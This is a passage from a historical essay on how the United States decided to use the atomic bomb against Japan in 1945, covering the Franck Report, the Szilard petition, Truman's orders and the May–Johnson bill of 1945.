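Other changes removed the central argument. The censor deleted the statement that the way the world first learned of nuclear weapons would be of great, perhaps fateful, importance, and the statement that a surprise attack might easily destroy all chance of an international agreement. The censor also cut the closing appeal to treat the bomb as a matter of national policy, and replaced the phrase about military tacticians with a milder one about considerations of military tactics. Wellerstein thinks this last change may show some irritation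 at the original.

Someone blacked out one further sentence so heavily that no published version included it. Wellerstein found an original copy in the National Archives in 2014 and could read the sentence, except for one word he was unsure of. The Franck Report warned there that early, unannounced use of the bomb might cause other nations to regard the United States as "a nascent Germany." The sentence contained nothing that could have helped anyone build a bomb. By 1946 officials were defending the attack, so the secrecy protected them from criticism by people who had worked for them.

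### The report in Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, hoping to give it to Stimson. An aide told him that Stimson was out of town, which was untrue, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck left the report with one of Stimson's assistants.

In a covering note, Compton urged Stimson to study the report but criticised it for ignoring the many lives that using the bomb would probably save. He added that without military use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. The first complaint was not quite fair. The Franck Report mentioned the saving of American lives and argued that the harm to any future agreement might outweigh it, although it gave no estimate of either. A public demonstration was meant to provide the warning Compton wanted, but he may have thought that only the destruction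 of a city would be convincing.

Nobody has established whether Stimson read the report itself, but Harrison summarized its main arguments for him in a memorandum of 26 June. By then the Interim Committee had already dealt with the matter. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded him and his colleagues, because they could write to Washington or go there and never get a reaction.

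The historian Peter Kirstein argues in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (2001) that officials also misdescribed the report. He points out that Compton told Harrison the scientists wanted to outlaw any use of the bomb in war, and that Harrison told Stimson they rejected its use against any enemy "at this time." Neither man mentioned the conditions under which the scientists would have accepted an attack. Kirstein is right that their opposition was conditional, but he goes too far when he concludes that they disputed only how to use the bomb and not whether to use it. The conditions included a demonstration and the consent of the United Nations, which did not yet exist, so nobody could have met them by August. Harrison's phrase was therefore incomplete, but it was close enough as a description of what the report meant for the coming attack.

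### The Scientific Panel's reply

The Interim Committee asked the four physicists on its Scientific Panel to comment on the first use of the bomb. They replied on 16 June in two pages that Oppenheimer signed for the group. Compton, at least, knew the Chicago argument well, because he had written the covering note to the Franck Report four days earlier.

In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), Compton, Lawrence and colleagues advised the government to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to ask how they might cooperate to make it improve international relations. They reported that other scientists disagreed about how to use it. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that an attack would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others stressed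 the chance to save American lives. They thought military use would also improve international prospects, and cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The Panel leaned towards the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

The four men ended by saying that, as scientists, they had no proprietary rights over the bomb. They said they had thought about the political, social and military problems it raised for longer than most citizens, but had "no claim to special competence" in solving them.

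The Panel expressed almost the same modesty as Franck and his colleagues but gave the opposite advice. That modesty also undercuts the Panel's main finding. Physicists could say how bright an explosion would be and how far away people would see it, but whether the sight would lead the Japanese government to surrender was a question about Japanese politics. The four had no training in that subject and, so far as their reply shows, no evidence about it. The committee nevertheless received the finding as the judgement of its scientific advisers.

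The Panel also judged a demonstration by whether it would end the war, whereas Franck's group had proposed one chiefly to make a later agreement possible. The Panel mentioned that purpose but answered only that others expected military use to improve relations between countries, and it gave no reasons for thinking they were right.

### The meeting of 21 June

The Interim Committee sided with the Panel on 21 June and recommended using the bomb at the earliest opportunity and without warning. According to Teaching American History's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the committee now called for a "dual target", meaning a military installation or war plant surrounded by or next to homes or other easily damaged buildings. This was slightly wider than the earlier formula, which had specified a war plant and workers' homes.

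The scientists had more success on whether to tell other governments about the bomb. Three weeks earlier, the committee had wanted to keep it secret from the Soviet Union until after the attack. It now advised Truman to tell Stalin, at the conference planned for July, that the United States was preparing to use a new weapon. Many of the project's scientists wanted this regardless of their views on the Franck Report, and the committee accepted that later cooperation would depend on Soviet confidence. The change fell well short of the Panel's proposal, since Truman would announce a decision rather than invite suggestions.

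At the same meeting the committee recommended cancelling Roosevelt's 1943 promise to seek British consent before using the bomb against a third country. Burr interprets this as an early wish for sole American control over the use of atomic weapons. Cancelling the promise would have removed the only formal check on the authority to use the bomb from outside the President's government.

### The objections to a demonstration

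The Chicago proposal avoided most of the practical objections raised over lunch on 31 May, because the explosion would take place out of Japan's reach. The bomb might still have failed in front of the delegates, but that risk fell sharply after 16 July, when the Army successfully tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. The test also weakens the objection that bombs were too scarce to use for a display, because the Army used one in the test anyway. If observers had attended, such as the Soviet scientists whom Marshall had wanted to invite, the test could have served as the demonstration.

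It is much less likely that a demonstration would have ended the war. The Franck Report expressed doubt that the first bombs would make Japan surrender even if they fell on cities, which left little reason to expect more from an explosion on a barren island. The Panel's judgement on this point was plausible, even though its four members knew little about Japan.

A demonstration would also have taken time. The government would have had to assemble delegates from some fifty countries, stage the explosion and wait for a response while the fighting went on. If the bomb could shorten the war, each week of delay would mean more deaths. The report weighed those deaths against the far larger number that a future atomic war might cause. The comparison is reasonable, but it justifies waiting only if American restraint would have made an agreement noticeably more likely. The report argued that lack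 of trust was the only obstacle, since every country, including the Soviet Union, would dread atomic war. It offered no evidence about what Stalin's government would accept, and that government might equally have taken a demonstration as a threat. Martin Sherwin, in Burr's summary, observes that the Chicago scientists and Truman's advisers both expected an attack on Japan to shock the Soviet Union, though they disagreed about whether the shock would help.

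The case for a demonstration was therefore unproven, but those who rejected it had not disproved it. Choosing between certain deaths now and a possible agreement later was plainly a political decision. It was the President's to make, but he received neither the Franck Report nor any full study of its proposal.

### Bard's dissent

Six days after the meeting of 21 June, committee member Ralph Bard wrote in his *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (1945) that he had felt since joining the work that Japan should have some warning, perhaps two or three days before the attack. His main reasons were the position of the United States as a great humanitarian nation and the American sense of fair play.

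Bard suspected that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He also proposed that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China after the July conference. They would tell the Japanese about the Soviet position and the bomb, and pass on whatever assurances the President cared to give about the Emperor. The plan did not include a demonstration, so it would not have used up a bomb or required an international audience.

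Bard was more candid about uncertainty than the Scientific Panel had been. He did not believe anyone in the country could give a worthwhile estimate of the plan's chances. "The only way to find out is to try it out," he wrote, and he could see nothing in particular to lose. Some of his colleagues would have replied that a warning would throw away the shock of a new weapon. Yet if his plan had failed, it might have delayed the bombing by only a few days, a much smaller loss than the Chicago proposal risked.

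Harrison sent the memorandum to Stimson, the committee's chairman, on 28 June. Historians disagree about whether Bard, the only committee member known to have dissented on warning, also spoke to Truman. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that he did, and that Truman said he had already examined the question of a warning. Barton Bernstein notes that Bard later denied meeting Truman, and the White House appointment logs support the denial. If they did not meet, Bard's dissent got no further than Stimson.

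### The Szilard petition

Szilard tried to bypass the committee with a petition to the President. He drafted it on 3 July and circulated it in Chicago and at the Clinton Laboratory in Tennessee, with a covering letter opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds. In the draft he condemned atomic bombs as a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities. The final version, dated 17 July, was more measured, and 69 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it with him.

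In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and his co-signers told Truman that the decision was his as Commander-in-Chief. They asked him to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs unless it had published detailed terms for Japan's surrender and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, they wanted Truman to decide in light of the moral responsibilities involved. They accepted that atomic attacks might be effective in war but, like Franck's group, thought that a country that set the precedent of using such weapons would find it harder to bring them under control.

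The petition did not call for a demonstration or a specific atomic warning, although later writers have often said it did. Eighteen scientists at Clinton supported Szilard's first draft but replaced its last paragraph with a demand for convincing warnings that the use of a new weapon would follow a refusal to surrender. Others there opposed Szilard. The chemist George Parker told Compton that the bomb should help American diplomacy tame the Soviet Union, and he and a colleague wrote a counter-petition calling Szilard's effort a breach of security.

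Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos. According to Kirstein, he believed scientists should not try to influence the officials who made such policy. A month earlier he had signed the Panel's advice on the same subject, which he could have defended on the grounds that the government had asked for it. But if scientists could advise only when asked, the officials who wanted to use the bomb also chose which scientists could comment on it.

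Szilard gave the petition to Compton on 19 July, with the signed copy in a separate envelope. He asked that only people authorised to open the President's mail see the names. Compton sent the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who passed them to Groves by military courier. Groves kept them for about a week and sent them to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima. Truman never saw them, because officials there decided that "no useful purpose would be served" by forwarding them to the White House, particularly as he was abroad.

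Army security officers took an interest in the signatures. Lists drawn up after the war sorted the signers into "important" and "not important" and noted who had left the project, though Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. *A Petition to the President of the United States* remained secret for years, and a stamp on one copy records that the Atomic Energy Commission cancelled its classification on 23 July 1957.

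## Who ordered the atomic bombings, and how the President stopped them

Groves drafted the order to drop atomic bombs on Japan, Stimson and Marshall approved it, and a general standing in for Marshall signed it. The order was already a week old when Groves sent Szilard's petition to Stimson's office on 1 August 1945. Truman had agreed to the bombing in conversation but never put an order in writing. On 10 August, the day after the second attack, he forbade further atomic attacks without his express permission.

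### Britain's consent

In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use the bomb "against third parties without each other's consent." They also created a Combined Policy Committee to manage the partnership. It met at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, with Stimson in the chair and Bush and Groves present. The committee's secretaries, Bundy and Makins (1945), recorded in *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* that Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson announced the British government's agreement to the use of the bomb against Japan. He added that Churchill might wish to discuss it with Truman at their coming conference in Germany.

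Wilson's statement covered Japan in general, without naming a city or limiting the number of bombs, so the British had no further say once they had given it. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history of the President's power to order nuclear attacks, describes how they soon lost even this veto. By early 1946 negotiators had reduced it to "prior consultation," and in 1948 a new arrangement declared the Quebec Agreement void. In 1950 Truman told the British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, only that he wished to keep him informed.

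### The order of 25 July

The order began when Air Force commanders asked Marshall for formal authorisation. As Burr reads the papers, they apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city. Marshall was with Truman at the Potsdam conference in Germany. On 22 July he asked General Thomas Handy, the acting Chief of Staff in Washington, for a draft. Groves wrote it and attached it to his *Plan of Operations* (1945), dated 24 July. He called the directive tentative and suggested that final approval could come later. The text went to Potsdam by cable, Marshall replied the next day that Stimson approved it, and Handy signed it. The main change was to add Nagasaki to the three cities Groves had listed.

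Handy (1945), in *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, told the commander of the strategic air forces to drop the first "special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. More bombs would follow on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff." The order set no limit on their number and required no further permission. After that, the pace of the bombing depended on Groves's factories and the weather over Japan. Groves planned to space the bombs at least three days apart. He expected a gun-type bomb in the first ten days of August, an implosion bomb about 6 August and another about 24 August, then about three in September and possibly seven in December.

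The order reserved only publicity to Stimson and the President, so Truman did not have to approve the second bomb. He did have to approve the press release, because commanders could not issue news of the attack without clearance from Washington.

In *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President*, a cable of 30 July, Stimson warned Truman that Groves's schedule was moving fast and asked him to approve a public statement. Truman replied by hand, "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2." He was referring to the statement, but Atomic Tourism's *Atomic Snapshots* (2021) treats his reply as, in effect, the authorisation to bomb Hiroshima.

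Bad weather delayed the first attack until 6 August. By Burr's figures, the bomb killed at least 70,000 people in Hiroshima immediately. Three days later a second crew set out for Kokura, ran into difficulties, and bombed Nagasaki instead, killing at least 39,000 immediately. Many more died later in both cities. The order of 25 July already covered the second attack and the change of city, so nobody had to consult Truman about either.

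### "Noninterference"

Groves wrote in his memoirs that Truman's decision was "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans." He meant that the Army had built the bombs, trained the crews and chosen the cities on the assumption that it would use the weapon, and that Truman let this continue. In an interview of about 1963, Groves said that recent writers imagined a formal paper in which the President named a place and a date, but "that is not the way it was done." Wellerstein, who has published part of the transcript, warns that Groves's late recollections are self-justifying. The word "noninterference" certainly flatters Groves, since the plans were his, but the papers of July 1945 support him on this point.

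Truman described his part very differently. For an off-the-record speech to journalists in December 1945, he wrote that at Potsdam he had made "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make." Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, argues that he claimed more responsibility than the record supports, since he had only concurred with Stimson, Groves and others. The Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* supports Truman's account, stating that he "of course" gave the ultimate authorisation. Stimson and Marshall answered to him, and he could have stopped them, but the Department does not identify any act by which he gave that authorisation.

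It is uncertain whether Truman saw the strike order. *Four Days in May*, an article on Stimson's role, says that someone "almost certainly discussed" it with Truman before Stimson approved it. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had found no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the order, and that Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have thought he needed to. Truman did know that an attack was close. He wrote in his diary on 25 July that the United States would use the weapon "between now and August 10th." It is much less clear whether he knew he was allowing a series of attacks with no fixed end.

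### Choice or inherited assumption

Like Martin Sherwin, Gar Alperovitz believes that Truman made a real choice, and he points to the alternatives Truman had. According to Burr, Alperovitz relies heavily on Japanese diplomatic cables that American codebreakers read in July. The cables showed that the Emperor wanted Soviet help in ending the war. In June the acting Secretary of State, Joseph Grew, had advised Truman that failing to clarify the Emperor's future would prolong the fighting and cause many deaths. Alperovitz concludes that senior officials knew that softer terms, together with a Soviet declaration of war, would probably bring surrender without the bomb.

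Alperovitz cites diaries as evidence of the motive. Stimson wrote in May that the bomb would be the "master card" in American diplomacy, and the former ambassador Joseph Davies recorded Truman saying he wanted to put off meeting Stalin until after the July test.

Some historians read the same evidence differently. In the July cables, the Japanese foreign minister also refused unconditional surrender, and Barton Bernstein, Richard Frank and Tsuyoshi Hasegawa all think the later messages show that Japan was far from ready to give in. Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko deny that Truman scheduled the conference around the bomb.

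Bernstein thinks Truman inherited the assumption that the bomb would be used. He bases this partly on the lack of any serious study of alternatives after Bard proposed warning Japan. He infers that Truman and his advisers considered the bomb a legitimate weapon and saw no reason to look for a way to avoid using it. He accepts that they hoped to impress the Soviet Union, but calls this a "bonus." Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, takes a similar view of Truman's role, and the briefing papers of April 1945 support it.

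The official records may not show every alternative to the bombing that Truman heard. The minutes of the White House meeting of 18 June refer to what was probably a discussion of the bomb only as "certain other matters." John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, later remembered proposing there that the United States offer to keep the Emperor as a constitutional monarch and, if that failed, tell Japan about the bomb. He said that Truman was interested but Byrnes blocked the idea. In another account, McCloy opened the subject by asking, "Why not use the bomb?" If McCloy's own memory was right, Truman heard at least one alternative.

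Truman also made a choice about the surrender terms. On 24 July Stimson tried to keep an assurance about the Emperor's dynasty in the Potsdam Declaration, the Allied demand for Japan's surrender. Truman left it out and agreed only that diplomats might convey it later. As Alperovitz argues, the omission may have affected whether Japan surrendered before the bombing. But no surviving paper records anyone asking Truman to choose between the assurance and the bomb. Bernstein and Norris are therefore more persuasive about the bomb itself, though Alperovitz is right that the diplomacy around it involved real decisions.

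### How much Truman understood

In his 2025 book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that when Truman agreed to the bombing, he thought Hiroshima was a military base and did not expect a second bomb so soon. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein writes that the President did not learn Hiroshima was a city until 8 August, when the attack on Nagasaki was already under way.

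The main evidence is Truman's diary entry of 25 July, in which he wrote that he had told Stimson to make "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" the target, "and not women and children," and that the target would be "a purely military one." He had just talked to Stimson about sparing Kyoto. According to Stimson's own diary, that conversation was about long-term strategy, because destroying Kyoto might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union. Ross (2026) explains in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* that Wellerstein thinks Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and that Truman came away believing he had chosen a military base over a city. Wellerstein also cites a sample announcement, prepared for Truman, that gave the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base."

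The evidence about the second bomb is a telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July. It said that the first bomb "of tested type" (the implosion bomb) would be ready in the Pacific about 6 August and the next about 24 August. It did not mention the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first implosion bomb, so a reader could easily have expected a single attack in early August. Groves's April report had listed both types, but Truman had shown little patience with it.

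Bernstein and Frank take the diary entry to mean that Truman either did not grasp the bomb's power or deceived himself about the target. There is also evidence that he had heard something closer to the truth. Byrnes went to brief him on 1 June, straight from the Interim Committee meeting that recommended targeting a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. If Byrnes repeated that recommendation, Truman knew that the bomb would fall on houses. Wellerstein allows that some conversations left no record, and he tells Thomas that he tries to mark where he is making an interpretive leap. His case is strong on the timing of the second bomb, because the telegram was misleading. His case on Hiroshima is plausible, but it requires that Truman forgot the committee's advice or never received it.

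### The stop order of 10 August

According to Truman's diary, transcribed by the Truman Library (1945), he met Groves, Stimson, Bush, Conant and others on the morning of 10 August to discuss how much to publish about the bomb. Japan's offer to surrender, on condition that the Emperor keep his powers, arrived the same morning. Truman discussed it over lunch at his desk and then met his cabinet. He does not mention stopping the bombing in the entry, but he must have written some of it later, because it refers to a telephone call from later that week.

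The same day, Groves told Marshall that the next implosion bomb was ahead of schedule. He had expected it to be ready after 24 August. He now planned to ship the final components from New Mexico on 12 or 13 August, so that the bomb could be dropped in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Groves did not need a reply under the order of 25 July, but Marshall wrote one by hand on the memorandum: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President."

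Henry Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman told the cabinet he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible." Truman did not like the idea of killing "all those kids." The figure may have come from an intercepted Japanese report that put the casualties at Hiroshima at 100,000.

Wellerstein (2018) calls Marshall's reply immediate in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, though he has since written that its exact circumstances are unclear. No written order from Truman survives, but Marshall and Wallace recorded the order separately on the same day, and their accounts agree.

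Truman stopped the atomic bombings on 10 August but was still willing to use the bomb. By 14 August Japan had still not accepted the Allied terms, and he told British diplomats "sadly" that he had no alternative but to order an atomic attack on Tokyo. The surrender arrived a few hours later. Truman's horror at the deaths was probably genuine, but the prospect of surrender also made it easier for him to stop the bombings.

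### What the stop order changed

Under the order of 25 July, the attacks would continue unless someone stopped them, so the President would in effect allow the next one if he misunderstood the plan or was busy with something else. After 10 August, no bomb would be used unless Truman ordered it. This also meant he would know about each attack beforehand, whereas he had apparently not known about the Nagasaki attack in advance.

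The earlier arrangement was already civilian control in the strict sense, since Stimson, who had approved it, was a civilian. On 10 August, without the public's knowledge, the decision moved from an appointed Secretary and his generals to Truman, who had been elected Vice-President before becoming President.

Bernstein and Sherwin argue that tighter control from Washington could have prevented the bombing of Nagasaki, because Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August would have been enough to make Japan surrender. Maddox replies that a second bomb was necessary so that Japanese hardliners could not explain the first one away. Even if Bernstein and Sherwin are right about Japan, Truman might still have approved the second bombing. But a rule requiring his order would have made him consider it after Stimson had briefed him on the destruction of Hiroshima.

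The new rule applied to dropping the bomb but not to preparing it. According to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023), Groves and Marshall agreed orally to hold back the third bomb's fissionable material until noon on 13 August, to give Japan time to surrender. When the deadline passed without news, Groves could not reach Marshall or Stimson. He and Handy felt they lacked the authority to delay the shipment longer, but Groves held it back anyway and told Handy that he was exceeding his own instructions. This is Groves's own account, and Wellerstein objects that Groves was otherwise doing all he could to have the bomb ready soon. If the account is accurate, then three days after Truman had stopped the bombing, an officer still needed permission to keep the material in New Mexico. Also on 13 August, General John Hull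 of the Army's planning staff discussed with one of Groves's officers how to use later bombs to support an invasion.

Truman's rule rested on a spoken instruction and a note on a memorandum. Early in 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning a strategic air force, wrote only that the times and targets of atomic attacks would be decided at "a very high level—probably by the President." The government did not adopt a formal policy giving the President that decision until 1948.

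## The May–Johnson bill and the objections to it

When Japan surrendered, the Army was running the atomic plants under wartime powers granted by Congress. The Truman administration's first attempt at a permanent law was the May–Johnson bill, which would have moved the programme to a commission of nine part-time members. Two Democrats, Representative Andrew Jackson May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, introduced the bill on 3 October 1945. Truman had abandoned it by the end of the year. Opponents attacked it as a plan for military rule. That was partly fair, but the commission was meant to be independent of politicians as well as generals.

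### From an expert commission to a bill

In the spring of 1944 Szilard, later one of the bill's leading critics, pressed Bush to plan a postwar commission dominated by scientists and other civilians. Bush took the scheme to Roosevelt that summer. According to Arms Control Today's *Civilian Control Of Nuclear Weapons*, he told the President that "experts" should run the commission, not politicians or the military. The encyclopaedia site Surf Wiki dates a proposal by Bush, Conant and their colleague Irvin Stewart to July 1944. The proposal reached Stimson in September, when Bush and Conant also urged him to support international control.

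Two lawyers turned the idea into a draft bill in the summer of 1945. Kenneth Royall was a brigadier general in the War Department, and William Marbury was a private attorney whom the department consulted. Their draft gave the commission nine members, including two Army officers and two Navy officers.

The Interim Committee discussed this draft on 19 July, three days after the first atomic test. Only four of its eight members attended: Bush, Conant, Karl Compton and Harrison, who chaired the meeting. The Interim Committee (1945) recorded "some divergence of view" about the officers. Bush and Conant wanted an all-civilian commission. Royall replied that atomic energy was mainly a military matter, and that Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected this. Harrison thought two other measures would protect the military interest well enough: the military advisory board already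 in the draft, and a presidential power to hand the whole field to the armed forces in a war or threatened emergency. Groves suggested that some members should have military experience without representing the Army or Navy.

The lawyers proposed a commission of five civilians and four officers, and half of the committee members present spoke against it. Arms Control Today wrongly describes the plan as the committee's own. Two lieutenants from the Manhattan Project's legal staff took the draft away to revise. The bill that May and Johnson introduced no longer reserved seats for the services, but serving officers could still hold places. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the two full-time posts, administrator and deputy administrator, were meant for civilians, although officers could fill them in some circumstances.

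### Powers and exemptions

The commissioners would set general policy at occasional meetings, and the administrator would run the programme in between. In July the Interim Committee had preferred to pay commissioners by the day because salaried posts might expose them to political pressure. It suggested salaries of about $15,000 for the administrator and $12,000 for the deputy. Groves wanted the administrator to work under general rules without seeking approval for individual decisions. Since the commissioners would have had other jobs, the administrator would probably have made most of the important decisions.

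The President would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, but the rules on their terms and removal would limit his power to replace them. A new President who disliked the commission's policy might have had to accept it for years. The Interim Committee also wanted to let the commission exempt some of its spending from detailed accounting by certifying that the national interest required it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that ran dams and power stations, already had a similar arrangement with the government's auditors.

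The commission would have had sole custody of raw materials, plants, patents and technical information. In his message to Congress of 3 October, reproduced by the Truman Library (1945), Truman asked for a commission that could buy or compulsorily acquire any mineral from which atomic energy could be derived, along with the land that contained it. Nobody could produce or use such material except on the commission's terms. The commission would also write its own security regulations. *The May-Johnson Bill*, a short official history, gives the penalties for security violations as ten years in prison and a fine of $100,000, more than six times the administrator's proposed annual salary. The National WWII Museum gives the same fine but a maximum of five years in prison.

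Truman told reporters that the first part of his message concerned peacetime control, and that control for wartime use would "be taken up at a later date," according to the Truman Library's *President's News Conference*. The bill therefore dealt with production, research and information. Authority to use the bomb still rested on the spoken instruction he had given on 10 August.

### The case for acting quickly

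Truman's main argument for haste was that the project was losing its people. He told Congress that many of the scientists, engineers and skilled workers on whom the plants depended were preparing to leave, largely because they did not know what national policy would be. An early law would persuade some of them to stay. The bill's supporters had a good point. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the new Commission's first chairman, on taking office in the autumn of 1946, found that the Army's atomic complex had decayed appreciably in the year since the war. Many people would have left whatever Congress did, but a year without a settled policy probably made the losses worse.

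Supporters also appealed to security. Groves, Bush and Conant told the House committee that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. Bush said that in a "nationalistic world" every people would want an equal footing in anything so powerful. Isaiah Bowman, president of Johns Hopkins University, argued that only the military phase of the war was over and that the country still had to be prepared.

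This was a strong argument for guarding scarce fissionable material but a weaker one for guarding knowledge. Stimson had told the cabinet on 21 September that "the secret will give itself away," according to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), and Bush and Conant had been saying much the same for a year. In July both had criticised the draft on these grounds. Bush thought its censorship rules were too broad and wanted the law to permit any publication that did not endanger national security. Conant worried about the commission's power over research and wanted a measurable limit below which universities could experiment freely. Karl Compton suggested basing the limit on the amount of energy released, and the committee agreed that the bill should require the commission to define one. Bush and Conant may have defended the bill in October partly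 because they thought the revision had dealt with their complaints.

Supporters of the bill, including Groves, also argued that more eminent people would serve as commissioners if the work was part-time. Groves repeated this point when he opposed the rival bill that replaced this one, according to *The McMahon Bill*. He was probably right that a university president or the head of a large company would be reluctant to give up his job. But such people, meeting only occasionally, would have depended on the administrator for most of what they knew about the programme.

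Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer, three of the four physicists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, also considered the bill acceptable, though with some misgivings. Their backing allowed the War Department to say that leading Manhattan Project scientists supported the bill.

### One day of hearings

Some members of Congress had wanted to study atomic energy before legislating. The Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945) reported that as early as September, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, moved to set up a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to investigate the bomb and its control. The cabinet was also undecided on atomic policy. At its 21 September meeting, which was mostly about sharing scientific knowledge with other countries, Julius Krug of the War Production Board asked for a six-month cooling-off period before any decision. John Snyder,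 who ran the office overseeing the economy's return to peacetime, agreed with him. May and Johnson introduced their bill 12 days after the meeting.

May held a single day of House hearings, on 9 October, and the witnesses were all close to the War Department. Szilard and two other Manhattan Project scientists, Edward Condon and Harold Urey, called the one-day limit a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion." Helen Gahagan Douglas, a Democratic representative from California, also objected, saying that the bill affected relations with every nation in the world and that "the American people must know more before their representatives act."

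The resentment is understandable, because members who had funded the project blindly during the war now had only a few days to consider a law that would place it under a body with its own secrecy rules. Groves made matters worse by refusing to give Congress classified information about the bomb. Arms Control Today observes that he inadvertently made the case for civilian control by doing so. Still, the complaint was about procedure, and longer hearings and fuller answers could have met it without any change to the bill.

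The bill made little progress in the Senate. According to the Congressional Record (1945), senators ordered Johnson's version to "lie on the table" on the day he introduced it, so no committee received it. Vandenberg then delayed it with a parliamentary manoeuvre. On 22 October the Senate created an 11-member special committee to make a full study of atomic energy. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists both Johnson and Vandenberg as members.

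May's House Military Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill. Its report, *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), included additional minority views. The bill never got past committee approval, so the National WWII Museum is wrong to write that it "sailed through the House."

### What the scientists objected to

Scientists at the Chicago laboratory and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, led the opposition. They had put up with Army control during the war but thought it unacceptable in peacetime, when they believed researchers should be free to exchange results again. Many had worked under Groves's rule that each person should know only what he needed for his own task, and they thought the bill would make such conditions permanent.

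They also objected on foreign policy grounds. Many of them wanted an international system to prevent an arms race with the Soviet Union, and argued that other countries would join only if civilians controlled the American programme. Like the Franck Report's argument, this one depended on winning other countries' trust. The membership of an American commission probably would not have mattered much to Stalin. But American diplomats would have found it awkward to explain a commission dominated by officers while they were proposing to give up the weapon.

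The research provisions worried the scientists just as much. The bill instructed the commission to promote the general welfare and the advancement of science, but a petition to May's committee from scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge pointed out that these instructions were "unimplemented" because the bill provided no way to enforce them. The Interim Committee had asked in July for a positive statement in favour of university research and had apparently got one, but it was only a statement. Edward Levi, a law professor whom the Chicago scientists consulted, objected that the bill amounted to an official judgement about how research is best carried out. Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson told May's committee that the bill's rules were so strict that they would keep young scientists out of the field.

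Even some who accepted the bill shared this fear. Fermi said that scientists were not refusing to work for the government but "cannot work for the government" unless research was free, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016). He thought the country would otherwise lose its scientific lead. He seems to have disagreed with the Chicago opponents more about how the commission would use its powers than about what research needed.

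### How they organised

Few Americans had seen scientists campaign in politics, and the scientists had little idea how to do it. They began with local groups, including the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and the Association of Oak Ridge Scientists. Szilard and others went to Washington to meet members of Congress. In November the local groups formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office in the capital and one secretary.

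The scientists had two advantages over the War Department. The public was fascinated by the people who had built the bomb, and the scientists could talk about it with an authority that almost no politician had. Organizations with far more members than the scientists' own groups also supported civilian control: the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. The scientists and their supporters set up an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy.

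Under this pressure, May agreed to hold a second day of hearings on 18 October, at which Szilard and Anderson testified. The transcript of the two days, published as the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945), runs to only 141 pages, but the extra day let opponents put their objections on the record and gave newspapers something to report. Szilard, whose July petition had never reached Truman, could now make his case in public.

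### Whether it was a military bill

The usual explanation for the bill's defeat is that it gave the military too much power. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a history of the law, gives this explanation and adds that the Army had approved the bill and helped draft it. Wellerstein calls it "the Army's Bill," and there is plenty of support for the label. A general was one of the bill's two original authors, Manhattan Project lawyers revised it, and Groves was among the main witnesses. A military officer could have become administrator, the most powerful job in the organisation, and it would have been natural for the scientists to imagine Groves in that position.

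The bill would have ended the Army's ownership of the programme. Arms Control Today goes too far in saying that the bill's purpose was to continue Army control over all nuclear programmes. In his message, Truman asked Congress to transfer every plant, stockpile and mineral deposit to the new commission, whose members he would nominate and the Senate would confirm. Even the July draft, which put four officers on the commission, gave it a civilian majority. Wellerstein notes that Bush and Conant helped with the drafting, and both had argued for a commission without any officers. Royall argued for including some partly because he expected it to please Congress.

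The bill allowed military domination of the programme but did not require it. The military's influence would have depended on whom the President appointed and on who became administrator. The scientists had good reason to distrust an arrangement that left so much to those choices. Barring officers from every post, as Bush and Conant preferred, would have made the commission fully civilian, but elected officials would still have found it very hard to control.

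### A commission beyond the President's reach

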